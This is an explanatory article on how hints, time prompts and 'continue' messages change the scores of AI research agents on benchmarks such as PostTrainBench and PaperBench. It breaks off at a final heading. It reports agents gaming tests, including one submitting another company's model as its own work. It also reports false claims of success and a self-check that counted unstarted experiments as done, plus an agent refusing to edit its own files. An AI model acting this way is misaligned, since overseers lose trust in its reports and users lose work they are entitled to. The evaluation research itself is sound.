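# Task hints, approach suggestions and time-remaining prompts in evaluations of AI research agents

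## What are research agents told before and during a test?

A research agent is a language model that works on a research task in a loop, running commands on a computer and reading the results, without a person steering it. Evaluators at universities, AI companies and government institutes now test how well these agents do machine learning research. They give the agent a problem, a computer and a time limit, then score what it produces. In written instructions, the evaluators state the problem and sometimes also urge the agent to keep working, tell it how much time remains or suggest a method. Any of this text may change the score, so readers of the score need to know what the evaluators wrote.

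### Why evaluators test research ability

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, so that each generation helps build the next. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that leading developers work from the same premise. Anthropic published an essay called "When AI Builds Itself" in June 2026, and in July OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. It is less clear how relevant test scores are to such forecasts, because most tests score agents on improving a fixed measure, while much research consists of working out what to measure. Kirgis and colleagues test agents on open-ended research, but they concede that AI research may be automated without it.

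Safety decisions are the other reason. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code sets out one way to meet them. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, a provider assesses a model's risks before placing it on the market and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. This assessment draws on tests of the model's abilities, so if a test understates those abilities, the provider may release the model with too few safeguards. Overstating them can cause delay and needless precautions. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says its example protocol for testing autonomous abilities aims not to be overly conservative.

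### From first instruction to final submission

An agent consists of a language model, which takes in and produces text, and a scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions, runs its commands and decides when the run ends. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop between them. The scaffold gives the model the text so far, runs any command in the model's reply, adds the output to the text and repeats. When the text grows too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold compresses it, so an instruction from the first minute may survive only in summary, or not at all.

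PostTrainBench tests agents on post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. The agent receives a small raw model, a benchmark (a standard set of questions) on which to improve it, one powerful graphics processor, internet access and ten hours. It gets no starter code or training data. When the run ends, the evaluators score the agent's saved model on the benchmark.

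Rank and colleagues print a condensed record of one run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, working in the company's own scaffold, Claude Code, had to make a small Google model better at writing Python functions. The agent drew up a list of seven items, checked the clock and the graphics processor, and measured the untouched model. It then searched the web for training data and wrote a training script with a filter to keep out the test questions. The first training attempt, on about 200,000 examples, was far too slow and timed out. With about four hours left, the agent cut the data to a tenth and trained again. It tracked down a missing configuration file, measured the result, trained once more in the last hour and copied the model into the submission folder. The run took 104 turns and lasted nine hours and twenty minutes.

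That test's time budget, the clock time an agent may use on one task, is ten hours. Evaluators often also cap other resources, such as money or tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and for which its developer charges. Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their agents six days, $3,000 for model usage, and a separate allowance for graphics processors. An agent can reach these limits at very different times. Waiting for a long training job uses up clock time but almost no tokens, whereas an hour of continuous reasoning may use a lot of money but little of a six-day time budget.

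A run ends when a budget runs out or when the agent declares itself finished. Claude Code can run jobs in the background, and an agent may wrongly assume that a job will continue after its last message. Rank and colleagues therefore added an instruction, for that scaffold only, telling the agent to let every process finish before it ends the run.

### What the instructions contain

"Instructions" here means all the text that evaluators write for the agent: the system prompt (standing text that the model sees first), the task description, and any messages that arrive during the run. The largest share is usually neutral text that states the task and the scoring rule. In PostTrainBench, the neutral text covers the goal, the folder for the finished model, and the software on the machine. It also prohibits the agent from training on the test questions, altering the scoring script, or starting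 from a version of the model that someone else has already tuned.

Neutral task text is hard to write. Researchers now often check it by analyzing logs, since the record of a run shows how the agent interpreted the task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists ambiguous task definitions and rigid scoring among the causes of scores that are too low. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a phone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They told the agent that it was being evaluated, that they would count any avoidable human help, and that it could hand certain obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs, to a human. They reasoned that without this explanation the agent might have avoided asking for help even where asking was appropriate, and they would have underrated it.

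The other three kinds of instruction go beyond the task and its scoring. Instructions about persistence concern when to stop. The simplest is "Do not submit early". Another is the continuation prompt, a message telling the agent to keep working when it tries to stop. Instructions about time supply a time signal, which is any information during the run about time used or left. The scaffold may send it as a message every hour, or the agent may have to ask for it, as in PostTrainBench, which has a small timer program that the agent can call. Instructions about method are approach suggestions, which name or point towards a way of working that is likely to succeed on the task. Rank and colleagues give none. Kirgis and colleagues had researchers write out the research questions from their own unpublished papers "without hinting at promising paths", and limited their own guidance to advice that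 would apply to machine learning research in general.

Some instructions don't fit into one category. Kirgis and colleagues also told their agents to explore for 48 hours before starting to write a paper, unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient. This gives the agents no specific idea to try and is closer to encouraging persistence than to recommending a method, though it implies a view about how to do good research. METR (2024), in guidelines for bringing out a model's abilities, suggests a scaffold that states how many tokens remain and reminds the agent to check its answer carefully. This combines a budget signal with working advice, so if the score rises, nobody can tell which one caused it.

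### An invented ten-hour task

The following task is invented, to show the four kinds side by side. An agent has ten hours to improve a small language model, and the bare description reads:

> The folder "model" holds a small language model. Make it better at school mathematics. You have ten hours and one graphics processor. Leave the improved model in the folder "submission".

With this text the agent knows what to work on, what it has to work with and where to put the result. Now the evaluators add a neutral sentence:

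> We will score your model on 500 unseen word problems, and an answer counts only if the final number is exactly right.

The agent lacked a target. "Better at school mathematics" could mean clearer explanations, harder topics or fewer slips in arithmetic, and an agent that spent its ten hours on explanations would have done something sensible but gained little credit. The sentence about scoring gives no advice on how to raise the score, but an alert agent will infer from it that a model gets nothing if it finds the right number and then garbles it, so spending an early hour on answer format is probably worthwhile.

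Next comes a sentence about persistence:

> Do not submit before the ten hours are up; if you think you have finished, look for something else to improve.

The agent learns what the evaluators expect of it, but nothing about mathematics or training models. On its own, "You have ten hours" could mean a limit or a request to use all the time, so an agent with a decent result after two hours might reasonably submit it.

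A sentence about time:

> Run the program "timeleft" whenever you like to see how many minutes remain.

A language model cannot sense time passing. It receives only text, and a three-hour training job may return the same few lines of output as a three-minute one. An agent could track time with the computer's clock if it recorded when it started and kept that record each time its context was compressed. Time-remaining prompts make this bookkeeping unnecessary, but the agent must still judge whether, say, five hours are enough for another round of training.

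And one about method:

> Consider training the model on step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model.

This time the sentence gives the agent part of the answer. Without it, the agent would have had to think of this approach, weigh it against others, such as collecting more textbook problems or rewarding the model for each correct answer, and use some of its ten hours to find out which was best. Observing how an agent does this is a large part of the purpose of a test of research ability. The agent still has to get access to a stronger model, generate the solutions, remove the wrong ones and run the training without breaking anything. An agent that cannot do those things will gain little from being told which approach to use.

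The unassisted score is the score an agent gets with the task description alone. In the invented case, that would be the bare text, plus the scoring sentence if the evaluators are careful. Published tests differ in what they count as unassisted. PostTrainBench's ordinary scores come from a standard text that includes the timer and a remark that the agent may go through several rounds of improvement, but suggests no method. Two scores that are both called unassisted can therefore reflect different amounts of help, and the only way to find out is to read the instructions.

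### How much help to give

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. Writing better instructions is the easiest way to do this. The British government's AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several other methods: giving the model a command line or internet access, generating many answers and choosing the best, building a better scaffold, and having several copies of the model criticise one another.

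The argument for giving models a lot of help is that those that fail a task without tools or a scaffold often succeed once somebody sets them up properly. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls this the "elicitation gap" and traces the idea to the testing organisation Apollo Research, among others. METR gives reasons why safety evaluators should care. Someone may steal a model, or download it legitimately, and then modify it. Even where that cannot happen, many people will try many prompts on a widely used model, and it is hard to set an upper limit on what they will find. A developer might also have tuned the model to fail the test while keeping most of its underlying ability, which is harder to hide if evaluators try to make the model succeed.

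Rules now reflect this reasoning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to both the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar promise from one developer's safety framework, though the reviewers wanted more detail on the resources those people are assumed to have. This approach implies giving an agent roughly as much help as potential misusers could supply themselves.

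That answer is hard to apply to research ability. The people most likely to set an agent to work on AI research are the staff of an AI company, who can supply any hint they know. They know which hints are good for solved problems, but nobody knows this for the unsolved problems that the forecasts are about. If the score on the invented task jumps once the agent has read the sentence about a stronger model, part of the gain comes from someone's knowledge that the method would work. Kapoor and colleagues accept the same difficulty in their own evaluations, where people may step in during a run. Stepping in gets the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, but it also makes it harder to separate what the agent accomplished from what the humans did. Too little help understates the agent's ability, while too much makes the score partly a measure of the evaluators' own ability.

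METR distinguishes "spurious" failures, which evaluators should fix, from "real" limits, which they may address using practice tasks but not in the final test. Submitting an unchecked answer with most tokens unused is a spurious failure, while lacking a task-specific hint is a real limit. On this view, instructions about persistence and time are mostly legitimate elicitation, but suggesting a method for a particular task mostly is not. METR describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses, and evaluators still have no agreed way to tell when help has become part of the solution.

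Some of the disagreement comes from using the score for different purposes. Kapoor and colleagues want early warning, so they look for the best an agent can do under favourable conditions and are willing to remove obstacles for it. Someone comparing ten models needs to know their typical performance under identical instructions, so a prompt that took a week to perfect for one of them doesn't help. Evaluators also have to decide how much work to put into elicitation. METR's *autonomy evals guide* aims for a level that a small, experienced team could hopefully reach within a month. Another team might still try a hundred more strategies and find one that helps a great deal, so METR asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

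## Why do agents stop before their time is up?

Agents often end a run with hours of their time budget unused. Stopping early counts as premature submission if further work would probably have raised the score. Unused time is easy to measure because the scaffold records when each run begins and ends, but researchers have much weaker evidence about what the agents could have done with that time.

### How PostTrainBench scores an agent

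The most detailed measurements come from PostTrainBench, the test of post-training. Rank and colleagues pair each of four raw models (Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B) with seven benchmarks. GSM8K tests school arithmetic, AIME 2025 tests competition mathematics, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and HumanEval tests writing short Python functions. BFCL tests whether a model can call a software function in exactly the right form. The other two are adapted from ArenaHard, for creative writing, and HealthBench, for medical conversations.

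That makes 28 tasks, each with ten hours on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. The leading agents attempted every task three times, and the other agents attempted each task once. Another language model then checks the agent's code for signs that the agent trained on the test questions or submitted someone else's model. If it finds any, the run gets the raw model's score.

To get one number per agent, Rank and colleagues average its results on each benchmark over the four models, then take a weighted average over the seven benchmarks. The weight of a benchmark is

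1 / (score of the officially tuned models − score of the raw models),

scaled so that the seven weights add up to one. The official versions are the assistants that the companies themselves made from the same raw models. On AIME they score 29.2% and the raw models 1.7%, a gap of 27.5 points, which gives a weight of 0.23. On BFCL the gap is 83.5 points and the weight only 0.07. Ten extra points on AIME therefore add about 2.3 points to an agent's overall score, and ten extra points on BFCL add about 0.7. BFCL still matters a great deal, because agents improve so much on it. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average there from 1.5% to 75.9%, which accounts for more than a third of its total gain.

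On this scale, the raw models score 7.5 and the official versions score 51.1. Opus 4.6 ranked first in the March 2026 paper, with 23.2.

### How long the agents worked

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically ended their runs within two or three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 checked the timer regularly and worked for longer. GPT-5.2, one of the three best agents, also left part of its ten hours unused. Some runs by Alibaba's Qwen3 Max ended after thirty minutes to three hours with no usable model in the submission folder. These are the clearest cases of premature submission in the study, since almost any further work would have helped.

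Rank and colleagues also report average run times for two OpenAI models at different settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Both models ran in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Average run time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | medium | 53 min | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | high | 1 h 39 min | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | low | 3 h 45 min | 15.5 |
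| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | medium | 4 h 3 min | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | high | 5 h 29 min | 17.2 |

At medium effort, GPT-5.3 Codex used less than a tenth of its budget. Its runs at high effort were longer and scored better. The longest runs of GPT-5.1 Codex Max, however, scored lower than its runs at medium effort, but that difference is no larger than the spread between repeated runs.

The researchers then varied the time budget. With one hour, agents scored about 10 to 12, compared with 7.5 for the raw models, and scores rose as the budget grew. Opus 4.5 levelled off at around five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. The latter seems odd because GPT-5.1 Codex Max used only about four of its ten hours on average. Perhaps the average includes a number of long, successful runs, or perhaps an agent that knows it has ten hours plans bigger training jobs. Nobody has tested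 either explanation.

Rank and colleagues also tried a budget of twenty hours, but abandoned the experiment because agents often stopped before working even ten.

### Stopping at the right time

Whether these early endings are premature depends on whether the agent's score has plateaued. If Opus 4.5 does about as well with five hours as with ten, it probably loses nothing by ending a run after six. GPT-5.1 Codex Max may well lose some of its score by stopping at the same point, even though the log would also show six hours out of ten.

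PostTrainBench's instructions set ten hours as "a maximum" and did not ask agents to fill the time. Graphics processors of this kind rent for about $2.50 to $3 an hour, so outside a test most users would be glad if an agent saved money by stopping early.

But a plateau reflects the agent's limits more than the task's. Opus 4.5 levelled off at around 17, far below the 51.1 of the official versions, so a more skilled agent had plenty left to gain. Rank and colleagues think the early gains are easy because raw models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format, which a short training run corrects. Going further probably takes other methods, such as training on the output of a stronger model, but the agents rarely changed method. They all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model on examples of good answers, and adjusted the data and settings between attempts.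 An agent that keeps refining one method will eventually gain little from another hour, so it may be right to stop even though a better researcher would carry on. The plateau is also an average over 28 tasks, so Opus 4.5 may still have been improving on some of them at hour nine.

### Why longer runs with higher scores prove little

Within each scaffold, agents that ran longer tended to score higher. Rank and colleagues infer that mechanisms to make agents use all their time "could yield additional performance gains". They may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence because it compares different models. A stronger model may work longer and score higher because it has more ideas worth trying. Making a weaker model work for the full ten hours would not give it those ideas.

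An agent's score can also affect how long it works. An agent whose first training run goes well has something to build on, while one whose attempts keep failing may give up. The successful agent then works longer and scores higher, although the extra hours did not produce its success. On easy tasks the reverse can happen, since an agent that quickly gets close to the maximum score has little reason to continue. This would hide a real benefit of extra time on other tasks.

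Changing the time budget is a better experiment than comparing run times, because the researchers decide which agents get more hours. It shows that cutting the time to one hour hurts agents. But a larger budget doesn't make an agent continue if it chooses to stop after two hours, so finding out how it would have done with more time requires resuming the same run. Rank and colleagues have since added "Reprompted" entries to their public leaderboard, for which a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped early.

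### Half the time for nearly the top score

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026), a study with much shorter time budgets, gives a reason to doubt that unused time always lowers an agent's score. It sets seven machine learning tasks with limits of 40 to 120 minutes on one graphics processor. The tasks include predicting the next character in Shakespeare, classifying small images and forecasting the temperature of electrical transformers. Unlike PostTrainBench, it gives the agent a working training script to improve. It allows no internet access and, except on one task, no pretrained models.

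Seven agents ran five times on each task in April 2026. Six typically used up their time budgets, but GPT-5.5 in Codex used an average of 50.15% over its 35 runs, ranging from 34% on a task of labelling every pixel of a photograph to 63% on image classification.

GPT-5.5 still came third, beating the supplied scripts by 28.7% on average. The leader, Claude Opus 4.7, used its full budget and beat them by 30.2%. Counting only each agent's best run on every task, the two are practically level at 32.5%, and GPT-5.5 had the best single run on four of the seven tasks.

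The results for individual tasks do not show clearly whether GPT-5.5 should have worked longer. On the pixel-labelling task, it stopped after 27 of 80 minutes and ranked fourth, well behind Claude Sonnet 4.6. The remaining 53 minutes might have narrowed that gap. But it came first in predicting forest types from tables of data after using less than half its time, and its 97.2% accuracy left little room for improvement.

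Kampa and colleagues also counted the training scripts each agent launched and found that those that launched more tended to score lower. Qwen 3.6 Plus launched the most, 36 in one run, and finished last. Many of its scripts tried new settings for the same basic design, while Opus 4.7 tried several designs and then consolidated. This comparison doesn't prove that launching scripts is harmful, just as the PostTrainBench comparison doesn't prove that staying longer helps, but it does show that an agent can fill its time without making much progress.

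### Late-2026 models that were asked to fill the time

Some newer models still stop early, even when the instructions ask them to keep working. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, removed the original time limits and added a sentence asking the agent to work "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Each agent attempted each task three times, and the longest requested time was typically sixteen times the shortest. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

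Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When given the longest time request for each task, Fable stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about a third of the requested time. When given the shortest, it usually ran over. Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of the time requested.

When the requested time was sixteen times longer, Fable worked roughly eight times longer on open-ended benchmarks, including the few research tasks in the set, but only about one and a half times longer on the rest. On one programming contest problem, it stopped after 61 minutes when asked to work for 150.

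An agent's run time doesn't show whether it worked until the end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 Astra runs that finished on time on tasks requiring tools. Measured by run time, all 49 used their full budget. In 11, the agent was still changing its result or waiting for a job it needed near the end. In 24, it was going back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then slept until the time was up.

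Asking agents to work longer seldom changed their scores. On nearly two thirds of tasks, each agent scored the same with its longest request as with its shortest, and it scored higher on only 23 to 25%. On roughly one task in eight, the score was lower with the longer request. The researchers ran each combination only once, so this suggests that some of the increases were luck too. The set also includes 52 exam-style questions, where an extra quarter of an hour is unlikely to make much difference, and only two tasks from PostTrainBench. The results are therefore better evidence that agents vary in how they use time than of how much research agents lose by stopping early. Individual losses can be large. On one task that involved operating a desktop computer, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

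### What might cause early stopping

Agents may stop early because of how they are trained. Developers train them partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the reward arrives when the task is done, the model has no incentive to spend another three hours on improvements. This explanation is a guess, because none of these researchers could inspect the training. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also suggest that control over run time may come from training tasks that emphasise instructions about duration.

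Early stopping seems to depend more on the model than on the scaffold. When Fable ran in Codex and Astra ran in Claude Code on a subset of tasks, each model largely kept its own pattern. Changing the model altered the response to a requested time more than four times as much as changing the scaffold did. Training could explain this, but so could other differences between the models. Sol and Astra also behave differently from each other, even though they come from the same company and share a scaffold.

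Kampa and colleagues favour another explanation for GPT-5.5, that it stops to save tokens, but they offer no measurement of this. An agent could also use more of its time without using many tokens, by waiting on a long training job. Nor does stopping early guarantee low token use. In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues counted about 10.6 million tokens per run for GPT-5.3 Codex at medium effort, in 53 minutes, and under a million for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, in four hours.

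Kampa and colleagues observed when GPT-5.5 stops. It trains a few small models side by side, often combines them into one, checks the combination with the scoring script, and ends the session once the result is good. Any explanation of why it doesn't then look for a better result is a guess.

Agents also stop before the work is done. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents as advocates for patients rather than on machine learning, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open. Only 219 ended because the agent reached the limit on actions. Of the final summaries that clearly claimed success, 32% came from runs that had fallen short. The paper attributes unfinished work mainly to agents not finding the route to the outcome, so a higher limit would probably do little for those that quit.

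False claims of success suggest that agents judge their own work poorly. In preliminary studies, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to rebuild computer programs without access to the hidden tests and then estimate their own scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overrated themselves by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself more than 90 for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself. It also worked much longer than Sol, for a median of 93 minutes, while Sol often stopped after about 30.

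Overconfidence could explain early stopping in that pair, but the other pair counts against it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were equally overconfident, yet Opus 4.8 worked for 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 for 17.5. Agents in PostTrainBench and 1GC-7RC can also run the scoring script whenever they like, so they can check their current score and only have to guess how much they could improve it. Misjudging the room for improvement might explain early stopping in research, but an agent's estimate of its current score doesn't test that explanation. In the open-ended research runs, Kirgis and colleagues found that agents stopped with hours and more than half their model budget left, although the agents' own reviews still rejected the papers.

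The remaining possible cause is lost context. Compression may remove the instruction to keep improving, or the agent's list of things to try. Rank and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted a ban on using a paid service to make training data, then broke it more than four hours later. They think the rule had probably dropped out of its context. They also think frequent compression lowered the same model's scores at high reasoning effort. Both are interpretations, and neither concerns stopping. The high-effort runs needed more compression but lasted longer than the others.

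A few runs end early because the agent refuses to do the work. In trials for 1GC-7RC, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the files in its workspace for suspicious code written by someone else and declined to edit them, which ended the run with nothing to score. Kampa and colleagues added a paragraph to every agent's instructions saying the files belonged to it, but Opus 4.7 still refused in one of its 35 runs.

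## How much do scores rise when agents are made to keep working?

Evaluators can make an agent keep working in several ways, from a message it can ignore to a scaffold that gives it no way to stop.

### Ways to keep an agent going

Suppose the agent in the hypothetical ten-hour task has a decent mathematics model after two hours and is about to submit it. The mildest way to keep it working is to warn against early submission in the task description, but this helps only if the agent still has the warning in its context and follows it.

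Evaluators can also remove the submit tool, which agents in many scaffolds call to hand in their work and end the run. The agent can still write that the work is complete and request no further command, so the scaffold also needs an automatic continuation prompt. When a reply contains no command, the scaffold adds a message such as "take the next step" to the text and calls the model again. The agent continues with its history intact, including its own statement that it had finished.

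Alternatively, the scaffold can let the session end, then open a new one in the same folder and prompt the agent to review and improve what it finds there. Software developers call this the "Ralph Wiggum loop". The agent usually starts with an empty context, so it reads the task description afresh and knows about the earlier work only from the files.

### PaperBench with and without an exit

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provided an early measurement from OpenAI, using models that are now old. It asked agents to reproduce the experiments in 20 machine learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but it may not look at their code. It must write its own, including one script that runs everything. The evaluators run that script on a fresh computer to tell real results from numbers the agent merely typed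 in.

The researchers wrote a grading scheme for each paper with one of its authors. The agent never sees the scheme. The schemes for the 20 papers contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria in total, which another language model checks. Some criteria ask whether the code is right, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. The criteria form a tree, and the score of each branch is the weighted average of the branches below it. If coding has weight 3 and matching the results has weight 2, an agent that earns two thirds of the coding credit and matches none of the results scores 40%.

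The system prompt of the first scaffold, BasicAgent, already told the agent to keep working until the 12-hour time limit expired. The task description also said the agent must use all its time unless it had reproduced the paper's core contributions. Starace and colleagues renamed the submit tool "end task" to discourage agents from calling it too soon. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still frequently quit early, claiming either that it had finished or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve. Most of the time, the models justified stopping by claiming that their instructions asked for only a partial reproduction. The instructions didn't ask for that, but they did tell agents not to worry about parts they failed to reproduce, which may have encouraged that reading.

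The researchers then built IterativeAgent, which had no submit tool and used prompts that told the model to take one step at a time. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Model | BasicAgent, 12 hours | IterativeAgent, 12 hours | IterativeAgent, 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 | not run |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 | not run |

The two OpenAI models gained a lot. o1's average score rose on all 20 papers, though by less than a point on one. Claude's average fell on 14. It dropped from 18% to under 4% on a paper about how training makes a language model less toxic, but rose from 12% to 26% on one about generative models.

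Persistence cannot explain all of this, because IterativeAgent differed from BasicAgent in more than the missing tool. Its continuation prompt told the model that it had plenty of time and should do the most important parts of the paper first, which is advice about how to work. Its system prompt added a request for tidy code and dropped several of BasicAgent's warnings, including one to check that the final script reproduced the results.

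Claude's scores roughly indicate how much these other changes matter. It seldom stopped early under BasicAgent, so it had little to gain from removing the exit, yet its score fell by almost five points. The same changes may have helped o1. In early trials, OpenAI's reasoning models tended to try to finish the whole task in a single reply, and the instruction to "take the next step" directly counters that. Some of o1's 11-point gain may therefore come from working differently rather than for longer. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have beaten o1's 24.4% if they had kept BasicAgent and only blocked the early exit. They did not run that version, which would have isolated the effect of persistence.

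The gain also came entirely from the coding criteria, where o1 went from 19.5% to 43.3%. Its score on whether the code ran went from 5.7% to 4.5%, a difference within the noise, and it matched none of the papers' results under either scaffold. Tripling the time to 36 hours added 1.6 points. Hourly snapshots of that long run, on a handful of the papers, show that o1's score mostly levelled off after the first hour. o1 probably scored so much lower with BasicAgent because that scaffold allowed very short runs, and a model of that generation probably gained little from most of the later hours.

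### GPT-5.4 and a person typing "continue"

PostTrainBench offers a cleaner comparison with a newer model. In spring 2026 Hardik Bhatnagar, one of the benchmark's creators, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was using about an hour and a half of its ten hours. On 10 April, Rank and colleagues added a "Reprompted" entry for the same model, in which a person told it to continue. *One Sentence Pushed GPT-5.4 to the Top of the AI Leaderboard* (2026), a blog post by the web company WebEdge, lists scores of 20.23 without reprompting and 28.22 with it. The increase moved GPT-5.4 from fourth place to first.

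Eight points is a large gain on this scale. The raw models score 7.5, so reprompting increased GPT-5.4's improvement over them by about 60%. The gain is also more than three times the standard deviation of 2.4 points that Rank and colleagues report across the model's three ordinary runs. Both entries use the same model, scaffold and time budget, so the gain is much easier to attribute to persistence than o1's was. But the result covers only one model, which was chosen because it was wasting most of its time. An agent that already works for eight or nine hours has much less to gain.

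The leaderboard gained a similar pair of entries for GPT-5.5 on 29 April. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which compares a new post-training system with existing agents, lists GPT-5.5 in Codex at 27.23 but has no reprompted row, so it provides no second estimate of the effect. GPT-5.5's score without reprompting is within about a point of what GPT-5.4 scored when a person prompted it to keep working.

The same comparison includes GPT-5.4 in AutoTrainess, a scaffold that gives the agent structured tools built on human training expertise. It scored 26.94 there and 19.00 in plain Codex, again a gain of about eight points. (The plain Codex score is slightly lower than the one on the April leaderboard.) About two thirds of the gain came from BFCL, a function-calling test, where the score rose from 24% to 97%. Better tools can therefore raise scores as much as many extra hours of work, and an agent that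 quits early may score low for other reasons.

Agents also tend to spend extra hours on the same method, as they did in the PostTrainBench runs. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined six runs by GPT-5.2 in Codex, each with ten hours and four graphics processors. All 64 of the agent's successful training runs used supervised fine-tuning. Telling such an agent only to "continue" gives it more attempts but no reason to try another method.

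### Relaunching the agent on its own work

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets no time limit, so lack of time cannot explain a poor result. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and stated what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. The 15 problems come from fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and the scientist's success criteria, then has to run the research and write it up.

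In early trials, agents often ended the session without a complete submission, so Lee and colleagues added the relaunch loop. Whenever an agent stops, they restart it and have it assess the state of its workspace, for up to five rounds. The relaunching ends early if the agent judges its submission complete.

Nine agents produced 135 submissions, and none met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed the honesty check, most often because the paper didn't match the code or the reported numbers contradicted the logs. Lee and colleagues give no scores for agents without the loop, so its effect is unknown. In 58 of the 64 runs they read closely, the agent was too lenient in checking its work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings each, but its launch script covered only one of the settings. It then built its completeness check from the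 list in that script, so the check reported 41 of 41 experiments done although four had never started. The agent kept relying on this check in later reviews.

This is a weakness of any loop that lets the agent decide when it is done. Relaunching helps an agent that stopped by accident or can see a gap in the folder, but it does little for one that repeats the same faulty check. In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement, then documented the shortfall or accepted a weaker solution instead of trying again.

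Longer runs did not score better either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro typically ran for 19.5 hours and passed 52% of the criteria for its research, while GPT-5.6 Sol typically ran for 2.9 hours and passed 75%. That difference mostly reflects the two models' abilities, so Lee and colleagues compared each agent's longer runs with its own shorter ones. They used Somers' D, a statistic between −1 and 1 that is positive when longer runs tend to pass more criteria. It averaged −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, the runs compared were on different papers, so a real benefit of extra time might not show up if harder papers both take longer and score lower.

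Autoresearch, a small open-source project from March 2026 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, instructs an agent to keep working until a person interrupts it, without pausing to ask whether to continue. The agent edits a script that trains a small language model, trains for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improved and undoes it if not, then repeats. Autoresearch is a tool rather than an experiment, so it has no matched run without the instruction to keep working.

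### What the extra hours can cost

An agent that has a good result and nothing left to do may spoil it if made to keep working, and the evaluators score whatever is in the folder at the end. Autoresearch guards against this by undoing failed changes. In PostTrainBench, an agent can run the scoring script on each new model and keep the best one. In PaperBench, it cannot see the grading scheme, so it has no direct way to tell whether its latest rewrite helped. Claude's losses under IterativeAgent could come from spoiling good results, but the changed prompts explain them equally well. Some of the AgentTime tasks that scored lower with a longer request may also have been spoiled this way.

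Longer runs also cost more. Starace and colleagues put the model fees for one 12-hour o1 run on one paper at about $400, or $8,000 for all 20 papers, before any grading. In PostTrainBench, the graphics processor is a large part of the cost. At typical rental prices, 28 tasks of an hour and a half each cost a little over $100, while 28 tasks of ten hours each cost $700 to $840. GPT-5.4 therefore used roughly seven times the hardware time to score eight points higher. That is cheap for finding out what a model can do before its release, but expensive for a routine comparison of twenty models.

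The effect on cheating is harder to weigh. An agent that stops after two hours submits a mediocre model without cheating. If the evaluators keep making it work, it may run out of legitimate ideas and cheat. The GPT-5.1 Codex Max run that broke the ban on using a paid service for training data did so after hours of failed training. Rank and colleagues also describe a run in which Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, repeatedly failed to train anything usable. It then submitted Alibaba's finished version of the model it was meant to train as its own work, and explained why in a note in its script.

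Neither agent was reprompted, so these cases show that a long struggle can end in cheating but not how often it does. Other evidence in the same study points away from desperation as the cause. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and was also flagged most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs, and Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Whichever explanation is right, cheating distorts any measurement of persistence. If the checker catches it, the run gets the raw model's score and continuing looks useless. If the checker misses it, continuing looks more effective than it was. Reprompted scores are therefore easier to trust when reported with the number of flagged runs both with and without reprompting.

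### Is the person who types "continue" taking part?

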